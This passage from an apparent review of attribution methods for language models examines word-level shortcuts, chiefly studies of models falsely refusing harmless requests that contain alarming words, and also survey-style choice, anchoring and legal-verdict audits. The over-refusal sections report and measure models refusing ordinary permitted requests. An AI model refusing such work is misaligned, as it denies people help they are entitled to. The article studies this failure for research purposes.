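The average loss in accuracy fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point. This intervention is much stronger evidence than the attention weights, because it shows that the heads contribute to the errors and that the model can classify most reviews without them. However, the positive actor's name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews by 11 points, while the negative actor's name lowered accuracy on positive reviews by less than one point.

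Switching off a head can also mislead researchers about its role. Other research has found that later heads sometimes compensate for a disabled one, so a small change in the output does not prove that the head was unimportant. Eshuijs and colleagues studied only actors' names, in one small model. A model can reach a verdict from a name alone, before it processes the rest of the review, but a shortcut based on the overlap between two sentences has no single position where a verdict could form. HTA may not work for such shortcuts.

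## Refusals of harmless requests that contain alarming words

False refusals suit this method unusually well, because the suspected cue is often a single word that researchers can replace with a synonym. *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced these refusals to the attention models give to words such as "kill". Later studies tested such replacements, and the most detailed one found no extra attention on the alarming words.

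### The same word in safe and unsafe questions

Shi and colleagues used the pairs of safe and unsafe questions in *XSTest* that share an alarming word, such as "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". A chat model has no fixed set of labels to explain, so they asked Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B to classify each question as safe or unsafe. They then scored the alarming word's contribution to that verdict in each layer $l$:

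$$I_l(i,j) = \left|\sum_h A_{h,l}(i,j)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{h,l}(i,j)}\right|$$

Here $A_{h,l}(i,j)$ is the attention weight between the word at position $i$ and the position $j$ where the model outputs its verdict, $h$ runs over the attention heads, and $L$ is the prediction loss. The formula multiplies each weight by a gradient, so a large weight counts only if changing it would change the prediction.

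The alarming words had similar scores in safe and unsafe questions. Replacing an alarming word with a mask marker usually lowered the score, and adding a system prompt that stressed safety raised it in every layer. Shi and colleagues concluded that the models use a shortcut based on harmful words.

A word whose importance doesn't depend on context would get equal scores in both questions, but equal scores can have other causes. The formula discards the sign, so a word can get the same score in both questions even if it pushes the model towards "unsafe" in one and "safe" in the other. "Kill" could also get equal scores when the model labels both questions correctly, since "person" and "Python process" could account for the different labels. Comparing only the alarming word's scores doesn't show how much the rest of the question affected the label.

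Refusals depend on more than alarming words, since adding the safety prompt raised refusal rates on the same questions. Llama-2-7B refused 38.0% of the safe *XSTest* questions without the prompt and 54.4% with it, and Mistral-7B refused 4.4% without it and 44.8% with it.

In another experiment, Shi and colleagues added alarming words to trivia questions without changing their meaning, by defining a label such as "[unethical]" to stand for an ordinary word and using the label in its place. On one trivia collection, Llama-2-7B refused none of the original questions and all of the modified ones, while GPT-4 refused 10% of the modified ones. The alarming word alone may have triggered Llama 2's refusals, or the model may have refused because swapping words for labels resembles an attempt to disguise a request. Repeating the test with a neutral label such as "[garden]" would show which of the two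 caused the refusals.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, replaced the alarming words in harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused to give a recipe for a "dangerous" party cake that could "explode" with flavour, and the gradient norm was largest for those two words. When they were replaced with "bold" and "burst", the model complied, and the gradient norm was largest for words like "recipe" and "cake". The model also refused a question about how to "bomb the test at school" but answered when "bomb" was replaced with "fail".

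Across Wu and colleagues' 582 harmless prompts, words such as "manipulate", "exploit" and "fraud" often had the highest scores. This is partly because they wrote the prompts using an automated search that added sensitive words, misleading contexts and strong emotion to requests, and kept the versions that Llama-3.1-8B refused most confidently. The replacement examples also lack a control, since nobody checked whether replacing an unremarkable word would end the refusal too.

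### Agreement with marked trigger words

In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) built a collection of prompts annotated with the words that may cause a refusal. It includes 340 harmless prompts. They compared the annotated words with those that three scoring methods highlighted in Llama-3.1-8B. Shapley scores matched the annotated words with an accuracy of 0.82, integrated gradients with 0.76, and removal with 0.71.

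These figures measure how well the methods agree with annotators, not how much the model relies on the words. A list of alarming words would do well on the same test without using the model. The ranking of the methods is also uncertain, because Llama-3.1-8B complied with 91.6% of the harmless prompts, leaving only about 29 false refusals to explain. If the comparison used only those, two prompts could account for the gap between 0.82 and 0.76.

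Refusal rates by prompt type are more useful for judging the heuristic. None of the four models that Yuan and colleagues tested refused any of the 25 questions asking for definitions or basic facts about dangerous things, so an alarming word is not always enough to cause a refusal. DeepSeek-Coder, one of the four, fully refused 64% of questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number, so a model can also refuse a harmless request that contains no violent word.

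Yuan and colleagues also used the Shapley scores to choose which words to target with three repairs: telling the model to ignore the word, rephrasing the prompt, and reducing the model's attention to the word. In Llama-3.1-8B, these repairs raised compliance with harmless prompts from 91.6% to between 93.0% and 98.7%, but they can also weaken refusals of harmful requests.

### Trigger words shared within model families

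If safety training creates these heuristics, models from the same developer should share some of them. In *Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs*, Pu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) searched for trigger words in 25 chat models. To save computation, they trained a small classifier to imitate each model's refusals and applied integrated gradients to the classifier. They divided each word's score by the word's frequency in English so common words would not dominate the results.

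Qwen and Gemma models often had the same triggers, including "sneak" and the word fragment "ians", while Llama models' triggers were more varied. Words related to theft or insults ranked high in several families. Pu and colleagues suggest that related models inherit triggers from similar safety training.

The imitators are a weak point in this argument because they could share biases that the chat models lack. All 25 started from the same pretrained model, DeBERTa-v3, and were trained on prompts from the same two collections. Dividing by frequency can also distort the ranking, because a word that is a thousand times rarer gets a thousand times the score for the same contribution. "Ians" hardly ever occurs as a separate word, which may be why it ranks so high.

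Pu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new harmless prompts around the top-scoring words, then measured how often the chat models themselves refused these prompts. The refusals show that the prompts are difficult for the models, but they do not separate the effect of a word such as "sneak" from the effect of the rest of the prompt.

### Harmless wording in safety training

Safety training often pairs harmful requests with refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can then associate refusal with everything in those requests, including harmless phrases such as "Can you help me" and "create a video".

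GPT-4o rewrote harmful training requests so that only the harmless content remained. A version of Llama 3 with its safety training largely undone refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests. It refused all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone, and 71.4% after fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answered questions.

The 100% refusal rate means little, because the same model also refused 96.4% of loose paraphrases that dropped much of the original detail, and it may have refused almost anything. The mixture is more informative, because there the refusal rate fell from 71.4% for the rewritten requests to 45.4% for the loose paraphrases, so similarity to the training requests mattered. However, the paraphrases change both wording and content, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

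Changing the answered questions in the mixture gives better evidence. With about 22,000 general examples, the model refused 57.2% of the questions in Koala, a collection of ordinary user requests, and 95.8% of school maths problems. With 248 examples based on the rewritten harmful requests, it refused 21.1% of the Koala questions and 1.0% of the maths problems. When looser paraphrases replaced those examples, the refusal rate on Koala rose to between 54.6% and 60.3%. The answered examples evidently needed to include the harmless wording of the harmful requests. The maths problems also show that a false refusal can occur without any alarming word.

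Xue and colleagues compared internal states at the last token of each request, rather than computing importance scores for words. They found that the harmless requests the model refused were closer to the rewritten training requests than the harmless requests it answered were. This similarity could be an effect of the refusal rather than its cause. The state at the last token already contains information about the coming response, so any two requests that the model is about to refuse may look alike there.

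### Stock apologies

Kim and Kim looked for the cause of these refusals in the training answers instead of the requests. They divided each refusal into an opening statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying which parts of the refusals the safety examples included.

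For Llama-3.1-8B, the share of safe *XSTest* questions that the model answered depended heavily on these parts:

| Safety answers in training | Safe questions answered |
|---|---|
| Statement, then explanation | 39% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% |
| Statement only | 48% |
| One of 15 different statements, then explanation | 55% |
| Explanation, then statement | 60% |
| Explanation only | 71% |
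| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% |

The result for "Thank you for asking!" is the most surprising, because the phrase is not a refusal. It suggests that much of the damage comes from a fixed opening that the model can learn to produce whenever it detects a surface cue. Explanations cut to one sentence worked about as well as full ones, so answer length does not explain the pattern.

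To see which words the models responded to, Kim and Kim blanked each word's embedding and measured how the uncertainty about the first token of the answer changed. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy $H$:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v), \qquad s_i = H(x \text{ with word } i \text{ blanked}) - H(x)$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the answer begins with token $v$. In a manual check of 79 safe *XSTest* questions, risky words dominated the scores for 60.8% of them in the model trained with statements and explanations. Meaningless words dominated for another 30.4%. In the model trained on explanations alone, words important to the request's meaning dominated for 98.7%, and risky words for none.

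This contrast probably overstates the difference, because the scores measure changes in entropy, not in the probability of refusing. Suppose that blanking "kill" lowers the probability of an apology from 90% to 10% and raises that of one other opening from 10% to 90%. The entropy stays the same, so "kill" scores zero even though it made the model likely to refuse. The two models also begin their answers differently. A model without a stock apology often opens with the topic, as in "Blowing up a balloon can be a fun and easy activity". A topic word like "balloon" will then affect the first token whether or not the model used it to judge the request.

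Kim and Kim got clearer evidence by planting shortcuts. They added the apology only to the roughly 51 safety examples whose requests contained one chosen word, and left the other safety examples as explanations. The table shows how many of the 50 harmless questions containing each word the resulting models answered. The third column gives the average for the four models that had the apology planted on a different word.

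| Word in the question | No apologies in training | Apology planted on another word | Apology planted on this word |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 83% | 70% |
| kill | 82% | 82.5% | 76% |
| money | 60% | 42% | 36% |
| steal | 64% | 65.5% | 52% |
| shoot | 88% | 88.5% | 72% |

Each word has its lowest rate when the apology was planted on it, and the average gap between the last two columns is 11 points. For "kill" and "money" the gap is about three questions out of 50, which could be chance. Most of the fall for "money" occurred no matter which word had the apology. About 50 examples were enough to tie refusal to a word, but the model with the apology planted on "shoot" still answered 72% of harmless questions that contained the word.

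### Replacing one word with a synonym

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) runs the replacement test on a much larger scale and includes the control that the cake example lacks. It covers five Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, along with Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-4-E2B and Phi-4-mini.

To choose the word to replace, they first appended alarming words and neutral partners, such as "bomb" and "garden", to 96 prompts. They recorded each model's internal state just before its answer and averaged the differences between the alarming and neutral versions, which gave a direction $\mu$ in which alarming words tend to push the state. Adding $\mu$ to the state of Qwen3.5-4B raised refusals of ordinary harmless prompts by 5.8 points, so the direction affects refusals as well as being associated with them.

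For a new prompt, they deleted each word in turn and measured how far the state $h$ moved back along this direction:

$$s_i = \big[h(x) - h(x \text{ without word } i)\big] \cdot \frac{\mu}{\lVert \mu \rVert}$$

This is an ordinary removal score, except that it measures the change in position along $\mu$ instead of the change in a logit. They replaced the highest-scoring word with a synonym without harmful associations, and sampled ten answers to each version of the prompt.

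On harmless prompts that the models had refused, this single replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 points in Llama-3.2-3B and by up to 28 points in Qwen3.5-4B. Replacing an inert word changed the rate by at most 2 points in any model. The words identified using the scores therefore did affect refusals.

Some synonyms changed what the prompt asked for, so only part of this effect is evidence of a heuristic. GPT-6 Luna, a language model that did not help write the synonyms, judged that 61% of the edited prompts still made the same request. On those prompts, the replacement lowered refusals by 2 to 16 points. The range was the same when counting only prompts that a second judge, Claude Haiku 5.5, also said made the same request. These smaller figures are the better estimate of how much the models relied on the word itself, although the edits that preserve meaning may also tend to be the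 ones that replace milder words.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues appended each of 71,583 words to a set of harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, and averaged the shift along $\mu$. They made similar tables for the other models, using fewer prompts. This gives every word one score per model, regardless of the request it appears in, which makes the table a direct measure of context-independent importance. They then replaced the word with the highest table score in each of about 250 harmless prompts:

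| Model | Refusal rate before | Fall after replacing the top word | Fall after replacing an inert word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 33.1% | 14.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 62.9% | 24.6 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 92.9% | 27.8 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 93.7% | 23.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.7% | 28.7 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.7% | 5.2 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 87.9% | 26.1 | 2.3 |
| Phi-4-mini | 48.1% | 20.4 | 3.3 |

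GPT-6 Luna classified only 33% of these edits as the same request, and refusal rates fell by 5 to 19 points on those. Even when all edits are counted, the models that refused most often still made most of their original refusals. Qwen3.5-4B still refused about 65% of the prompts once the top word was gone. Other causes could include a second alarming word or the topic as a whole.

Ordinary phrases can also contribute to refusals. In 57 harmless prompts, the deletion procedure selected a phrase such as "what steps" instead of a single word, and deleting the phrase lowered refusals by 4 to 50 points. Deletion also changes the request, so the drop doesn't prove that the model used a heuristic. But "what steps" is not alarming, and its influence fits Xue and colleagues' argument that models learn to associate generic requests for help with refusal.

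### How much the context changes a word's effect

The tables also show that few alarming words have a fixed effect. On harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tends to refuse, "hack" ranked at the 99th percentile and "shoot" at the 91st. In a second table, based on ordinary prompts that the model almost always answers, they ranked at the 49th and 25th. The rank correlation between the two tables was only 0.32.

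Similarly, the difference between two words' table scores barely predicted how much swapping them would change refusals of a particular prompt (correlations of −0.05 to 0.16). The shift that the swap caused in that prompt predicted the change better (correlations of 0.31 to 0.80). An auditor can therefore use average scores to pick candidate words, but has to measure their effects in the actual requests.

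All the models nevertheless share some sensitivity, since 60 words were in the top 1% of all eight tables. The table for Qwen3.5-4B had a rank correlation of 0.76 with that of Qwen3.5-9B and 0.36 with that of Phi-4-mini. This supports Pu and colleagues' finding that related models share triggers, without relying on imitators as they did. But Qwen3.5 was the only family with more than one model in the test.

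A word can also cause a refusal by changing how the model interprets the request. Zhang and colleagues appended ten top-ranked words, including sexual terms and slurs, to harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B refused less than 1% of the time. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. In 98.6% of these refusals, the response treated the added word as part of the request. The model may therefore have refused because it misinterpreted the request, rather than because it applied a rule that ignores everything except the word.

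### The conflict over attention

Zhang and colleagues also found no evidence that Qwen3.5-4B gives alarming words extra attention when it is about to answer. Summed over all 128 attention heads, the attention weight was 7.17 on an alarming word and 7.36 on its neutral partner, a difference well within the margin of error. Heads that attend directly to the word accounted for 1% of the shift along $\mu$, while feed-forward layers accounted for 73%. No attention statistic predicted which words would increase refusals.

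Shi and colleagues blamed false refusals on too much attention to harmful words, but much of the apparent conflict with this finding arises because the two studies measured different things. Shi and colleagues' score is attention multiplied by a gradient. If "bomb" and "garden" both have an attention weight of 0.05, but the gradient is 2 for "bomb" and 0.2 for "garden", the scores are 0.1 and 0.01. The model attends equally to both words, and only the effect of that attention differs.

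The studies also differ in that Shi and colleagues mainly compared one word in two contexts, while Zhang and colleagues compared two words in the same context. Where the studies overlap, their results partly agree. Zhang and colleagues found that "kill" was the top word in both the safe and unsafe questions of *XSTest*, which matches the similar scores in the earlier study. However, the position along $\mu$ separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.998. The model can therefore distinguish the two contexts even when "kill" is equally prominent in both, so equal scores alone don't show that it ignores the context.

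The feed-forward layers behind the 73% figure work on each position separately, so something else, such as attention, must first bring them information from the word's position. The 1% covers only direct reads by standard attention heads, which Qwen3.5-4B has in only 8 of its 32 layers. The other 24 use Gated DeltaNet, which passes information along in a running memory and has no attention weights of this kind. Information can also travel in stages, from the word to a later token and from there to the end of the prompt.

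A simple classifier could still distinguish the value vectors those heads read at alarming words from the ones they read at neutral words, with an accuracy of 0.92 to 0.98. Heads can therefore move different information from words that get equal attention weights, which is the general weakness of using attention weights as importance scores.

The stages of this process may also explain why results differ on which layers matter most. Wu and colleagues used a score like Shi and colleagues' on Llama-3.1-8B and found that alarming words had the strongest influence in the first 15 layers. In Qwen3.5-4B, nearly all of the shift along $\mu$ arises from layer 18 onwards. Both results could be right if a model passes on information about the word in early layers and turns it into a refusal later.

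Two differences between the studies remain. First, Shi and colleagues asked their models to judge whether a question was safe, which may itself direct attention to alarming words, whereas Zhang and colleagues studied the point just before an actual answer. Second, Llama 2 uses standard attention in every layer, so attention to the alarming word could matter more in that model. Yuan and colleagues' repair offers some support for this. It reduced attention to trigger words, and Llama-2-13B's compliance with harmless prompts rose from 86.8% to 96.4%. But the repair also adjusted the model's output scores, so the gain may not come from attention alone.

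An intervention on one model could settle whether refusals depend on the final position attending directly to the alarming word or on information passed through intermediate positions. Researchers would take harmless requests that a standard-attention model refuses, block the final position from attending to the alarming word, and measure the probability of an apology. They would then block every position after the word from attending to it, and repeat both steps with a neutral word as a control. If direct attention drives the refusals, the first block should remove most of the alarming word's effect. If the information passes through intermediate positions, the first block should change little and the second should change a lot.

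## Audits of simulated choices and judgements

Users notice a false refusal because the model declines to help them. But when a model picks one of two flights or grades an essay, more than one answer can look reasonable, and the answer alone does not show which part of the prompt produced it.

Economists, political scientists and marketing researchers now use language models as survey respondents, which is faster and cheaper than recruiting people. Other researchers use them as judges, to grade texts or decide cases. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) reports mixed evidence that models answer as people would. It cites a study by Brand and colleagues in which a model's estimates of what customers would pay were sometimes close to those from human surveys, but were often inaccurate and in some cases had the wrong sign.

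If a model matches human choices because of how the question is laid out, the match may disappear in a questionnaire with a different layout. Besides checking whether a model agrees with people, a researcher therefore needs to know how much of its answer depends on the products and how much on the wording.

### Invisible characters and a choice of flights

The current version of Mohammadi's paper tests four models from 2026 with downloadable weights: Qwen 3.8 27B, Meta's Muse Glimmer, and two sizes of Google's Gemma 4. His main example offers two flights from Chicago to Atlanta. Flight A costs \$200 and takes 5 hours, and Flight B costs \$350 and takes 2 hours. The prompt ends with "Answer with a single letter, A or B."

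Muse Glimmer chose the cheaper flight with a probability of 0.438. When Mohammadi added four invisible zero-width spaces, the probability rose to 0.531, making the cheaper flight the more likely choice. Adding five blank lines lowered the probability in Gemma 4 12B from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi calls this dependence on tokens that do not change the options "token noise". Repeating the same question cannot reveal it, because the model's probabilities change only when the text does.

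He measures each answer by its log-odds:

$$f(x) = \log\frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{B})}$$

The log-odds are 0 when both answers are equally likely, about 2.2 when A has a probability of 0.9, and about −2.2 when B does. Log-odds also show changes that are hard to see in probabilities. No matter how many blank lines Mohammadi added, Gemma 4 31B never gave the cheaper flight a probability above 0.001, but its log-odds varied by up to 5.19.

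### Dividing a change among edits

To compare the effects of wording and price, Mohammadi wrote ten small edits to the flight question, such as replacing "Flight" with "Option" or a comma with a semicolon. An eleventh edit changed the price of Flight A to its other level. He ran all 2,048 combinations of the edits as prompts and calculated each edit's exact Shapley value, a method he calls the edit game. Unlike most methods that remove words, the edit game uses only complete questions that a researcher could have written.

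He repeated the game for sixteen versions of the question with different prices and travel times. In Qwen and Muse Glimmer, the ten wording edits together received more credit than the price change in half of the versions. In the two Gemma models, the price change outweighed all ten edits in three quarters of them.

The comparison sets the summed effects of ten edits against the effect of one price change, so it does not mean that a semicolon matters as much as \$150. In Muse Glimmer, the median size of the price effect was 1.51 log-odds, and the largest median for a single edit was 0.33. The result for Qwen is less certain because its software could return scores up to 0.31 log-odds apart for the same prompt, more than the median effect of most of the edits.

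Small changes to a question's wording can change a survey's conclusions. Mohammadi fitted each model's log-odds to the differences in price and time to estimate how much it would pay to save an hour of travel. Across 1,024 wordings of the question, the estimate ranged from about \$47 to \$86 an hour for Muse Glimmer, but only from \$44 to \$57 for Gemma 4 31B. A researcher who tried several wordings could report whichever figure suited them, a practice Mohammadi calls prompt hacking.

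### Dividing an answer among words

Mohammadi's second method, the word game, divides credit for a single answer among 49 pieces of the flight question. Most pieces are single words, but each price or travel time forms one piece with its unit, and line breaks and some punctuation marks are separate pieces. An underscore replaces each missing word. He estimated the Shapley values $s_i$ from 1,000 random orderings of the pieces, which takes up to 50,000 prompts.

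He then calculated the attribute share, the part of all credit that falls on the set $A$ of prices and travel times:

$$q = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} |s_i|}{\sum_{i} |s_i|}$$

In Muse Glimmer's answer, the two prices and two travel times received 11.2% of the credit. The final "B." of the instruction received more than any other piece. The models' median shares for the prices and times, taken across the sixteen versions of the question, ranged from 8.6% to 37.7%.

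For comparison, if all 49 pieces had equal credit, the four prices and times would have a share of 4/49, or 8.2%. The last column of the table uses the median share to compare the average credit of a price or time with the average credit of the other pieces.

| Model | Median attribute share | Credit per price or time, relative to other pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 8.6% | 1.1 times |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% | 2.7 times |
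| Gemma 4 12B | 26.3% | 4.0 times |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.7% | 6.8 times |

The Gemma models clearly give prices and times more weight than ordinary words, although most of the total attribution goes to the rest of the prompt. By this measure, Muse Glimmer gives prices and times about the same weight as other words.

### Three answers about the same word

Muse Glimmer looks quite different when the effect of the same words is measured by removing them. For each piece of the prompt, Mohammadi reports its Shapley value, its effect when it is the only piece added to a prompt of underscores, and its effect when it is the only piece missing from the full prompt. A positive number means the piece shifts the choice towards Flight A.

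| Piece | Shapley value | Effect alone | Effect in the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "\$200" (Flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "\$350" (Flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B:" before the second flight | −0.95 | −3.88 | −1.75 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |

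In the full prompt, the two prices and two travel times all push the answer in the direction a sensible traveller would expect. The low price of A and the high price of B favour A, and the travel times favour B. All four are among the seven pieces of the prompt with the largest effects. Calculating their share from Mohammadi's removal effects instead of his Shapley values gives about 25% of the total, more than double the original 11.2%.

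The Shapley values are smaller because they average over prompts in which underscores replace many of the other words. "\$350" has little effect in a row of underscores because nothing there shows what costs that much. The letter "B" has its largest effect in such prompts. A model given underscores and a single "B" probably tends to repeat the letter, and this tendency counts towards the Shapley value although no survey would use such a prompt.

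A piece of the prompt can also have a large effect despite a small Shapley value. When Mohammadi added the sentence "You are a consumer" before the flight question, the probability that Gemma 4 12B would choose the cheaper flight fell from 0.915 to 0.562. The sentence received only 1.0% of the Shapley credit, but it changed how the model used the rest of the prompt, and the share of credit for the prices and times rose from 21.2% to 33.5%.

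### Is a low share a sign of a heuristic?

The attribute share depends heavily on how the auditor divides the prompt. Mohammadi tested this with Qwen on the sixteen flight questions:

| Division of the prompt | What replaces missing words | Median share |
|---|---|---|
| 49 separate pieces | Underscores | 19.1% |
| 49 separate pieces | Nothing | 24.6% |
| 49 separate pieces | Random tokens, five draws | 19.4–23.3% |
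| Ten phrases, such as "costs \$200" | Underscores | 40.8% |
| Four prices and times, with all other words as one piece | Underscores | 64.7% |

The reference input makes little difference here, but changing the grouping more than triples the share. A phrase such as "costs \$200" includes the credit previously given to "costs" alone. When all other words form one piece, their positive and negative effects can cancel out. Each figure measures something slightly different, so a statement such as "19% of the answer comes from the products" means little unless readers know how the input was divided.

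A low share is also weak evidence of a heuristic because every question needs words that are not prices. The instruction specifies that the answer should be "A" or "B", and the labels show which price belongs to which flight. A competent reader uses these words too. Mohammadi does not treat their credit as an error, and he found that all four models could use the prices and times, since every model gave the better flight a probability above 0.9 in the ten versions where one flight was better in some respect and worse in none.

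An auditor who suspects that a model prefers the letter "B" can learn more by swapping the two flights than from the share. If the model still chooses "B" after the swap, the letter or the second position may be influencing it. Changing the labels to "1" and "2" helps to tell these two influences apart.

### A price cue in 1,024 wordings

Advertisers write "only \$200" to make a price seem low. When Mohammadi inserted "only" before the price of Flight A, Muse Glimmer's probability of choosing the cheaper flight rose from 0.438 to 0.531. Four invisible spaces had produced exactly the same change, so the rise alone does not establish a human-like framing effect, in which presenting the same facts differently changes the choice.

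Mohammadi therefore inserted "only" into all 1,024 combinations of the ten wording edits. The word made the model less likely to choose the cheaper flight in 429 combinations and more likely in 347, and it had no effect in 248. The average effect was close to zero. When "is priced at" replaced "costs" and nothing else was edited, adding "only" had no effect. The apparent framing effect depended on the original sentence, and a researcher who started from another reasonable wording could have found the opposite.

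Some effects persisted when the wording changed. In Gemma 4 31B, "only" lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper flight in 1,021 of the 1,024 wordings, and in Gemma 4 12B it did so in 994. This is the opposite of what an advertiser intends by using the word. The effect was almost as consistent when the flights changed places, so it does not depend on the cheaper flight's letter.

Muse Glimmer responded just as regularly to a second cue. Writing that Flight B costs "as much as \$350" should make it less attractive, but in every wording it lowered the probability of choosing the cheaper Flight A. Testing a single wording could not have distinguished this stable effect from the unstable effect of "only".

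### Anchoring: estimates that follow an arbitrary number

Anchoring is the tendency for a number people have just seen to influence their estimates. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

*CBEVAL* (Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to trace such effects in GPT-4o with Shapley values for words. To reduce computation, it kept some words of each prompt fixed and scored only the rest. In one prompt, a friend guesses that a hidden jar contains 750 jellybeans, and the model must choose between 50, 200, 800 and 1,200. The model chose 800, and "750" had the second-highest score, which suggests that the model used the guess. This is not clearly a mistake, because the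 prompt contains no other information about the jar and a sensible person might follow the friend too. A random number from a wheel is a better test because it carries no information about the answer.

The second example from Shaikh and colleagues lacks a control. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 miscounted the letter "r" in "barrier" as 2, but gave the correct answer, 3, after the prompt added that a friend insists on 4. Shaikh and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, since the answer moved towards 4 and "4" had a high importance score. They also suggest that the remark made the models reflect on the count. Changing the friend's number to 1 would separate the two explanations, because anchoring should then lower the answer.

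In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) used the wheel design with several questions and two separate measures. He tested six small, older models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B. For each prompt, he calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rescaled these probabilities to add up to 1, and took the probability-weighted average of the answers. He compared the results for a low and a high number.

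The estimates mostly moved towards the number. With 10 and 65 as the numbers, the median shift across the models was 7.17 percentage points. The shift for Tversky and Kahneman's participants was 20 points, but that was on a single question, which Valencia-Clavijo left out of his average, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

For the second measure, he divided each prompt into four fields: the opening scene, the comparison, the question and the number. He scored the number by its Banzhaf value, which averages a field's effect over all subsets of the other fields:

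$$b_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

With four fields there are only 16 subsets, so he could calculate the values exactly. For each field, the other three form eight subsets, and the Banzhaf value weights each by 1/8. The Shapley value weights the empty and full subsets by 1/4 each and the six in between by 1/12 each. The Banzhaf value is therefore less sensitive to nearly empty or complete prompts, but it lacks completeness, so the words' values may not add up to the total change in output. If a model outputs 6 when three words are all present and 0 otherwise, each word has a Shapley value of 2 but a Banzhaf value of 1.5, for a total of 4.5 instead of 6.

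The two measures often gave conflicting results. GPT-Neo-125M's estimates mostly rose with the higher number, but the Banzhaf value of the number field frequently fell. The shifts in Falcon-RW-1B's estimates were fairly large, but its Banzhaf values changed in both directions. Valencia-Clavijo concludes that the measures describe different aspects of a model's sensitivity.

A likely reason is that he averages the Banzhaf values over all 101 possible answers. Suppose the high number doubles the probability of every percentage from 0% to 100%. The Banzhaf value rises by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, but the estimate stays the same because the answers' relative probabilities have not changed. If the high number instead makes high answers more likely and low answers less likely, the estimate rises while the average Banzhaf value may not change. The average therefore measures whether the number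 makes percentages more likely in general, not whether it anchors the estimate. Scoring the estimate, or the log-odds of a high answer against a low one, would test for anchoring more directly.

The study's significance tests also call for caution because they treat the 101 answers as separate observations, although all of them come from the same pair of prompts. Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges that the answers are not independent and that the tests do not apply to unseen prompts. The evidence about other questions comes from just five questions, each tried with two pairs of numbers.

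### Irrelevant phrases behind correct verdicts

Scores for single words cannot show whether a model connects each act in a legal case to the right person. *Can LLMs Reason Soundly in Law?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores interactions between phrases. It tests two general models with 14 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1, and two smaller models trained on legal texts, SaulLM-7B and BAI-Law-13B. The legal tasks included naming the offence in real criminal cases or simplified versions of them.

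Two senior lawyers chose ten informative phrases in each case, and the researchers ran the model on all 1,024 combinations of masked and unmasked phrases. They described its output as a sum of two kinds of effect. An AND effect counts only when all the phrases in a group are present, and an OR effect counts when at least one of them is. If $T$ is the set of unmasked phrases, the output is

$$f(T) = f(\emptyset) + \sum_{\emptyset \neq S \subseteq T} I_S^{\text{AND}} + \sum_{S \cap T \neq \emptyset} I_S^{\text{OR}}$$

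Many choices of effects satisfy this equation, so the researchers looked for the one with the smallest total strength.

Sixteen legal experts and volunteers then sorted the phrases by majority vote. Relevant phrases justify the verdict, irrelevant phrases do not, and forbidden phrases, such as those describing another person's crime, would be a mistake to use. An AND effect counts as reliable if its group includes a relevant phrase and no forbidden one. An OR effect is split equally among its phrases, and only the relevant phrases' shares count as reliable.

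In one case, Andy and Bob argue with Charlie. Andy chases Charlie with an axe, bites him and injures him slightly, and Bob then kills Charlie with a shovel. SaulLM correctly named Andy's offence as assault, but only 41.5% of the total strength of the words' effects on its judgement was reliable. "Bit" and "slightly injured" raised the score for assault by 0.33 and 0.47. "With a shovel", which describes Bob's attack, raised it by 0.93, and "death", which Bob caused, lowered it by 1.04. For BAI-Law, the reliable share was 44.5%. Chen and colleagues report that, across 100 cases from each of five datasets, over half of the effects were unreliable, even when the verdicts looked correct.

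Only about 0.5% of the effects were strong, which would not happen for an arbitrary set of outputs. This suggests that the model follows these rules. The description also fits the model's output on every masked text, but that is weaker evidence because about 2,000 possible effects can always fit 1,024 outputs exactly.

Another difficulty is that the AND effect of a single phrase, much like the effect alone in the flight question, comes from texts in which the other nine phrases are masked. So "death" may matter more in a text with gaps than in the complete case. Replacing Bob's attack with something harmless while leaving Andy's acts unchanged would show whether the attack influences the verdict on Andy.

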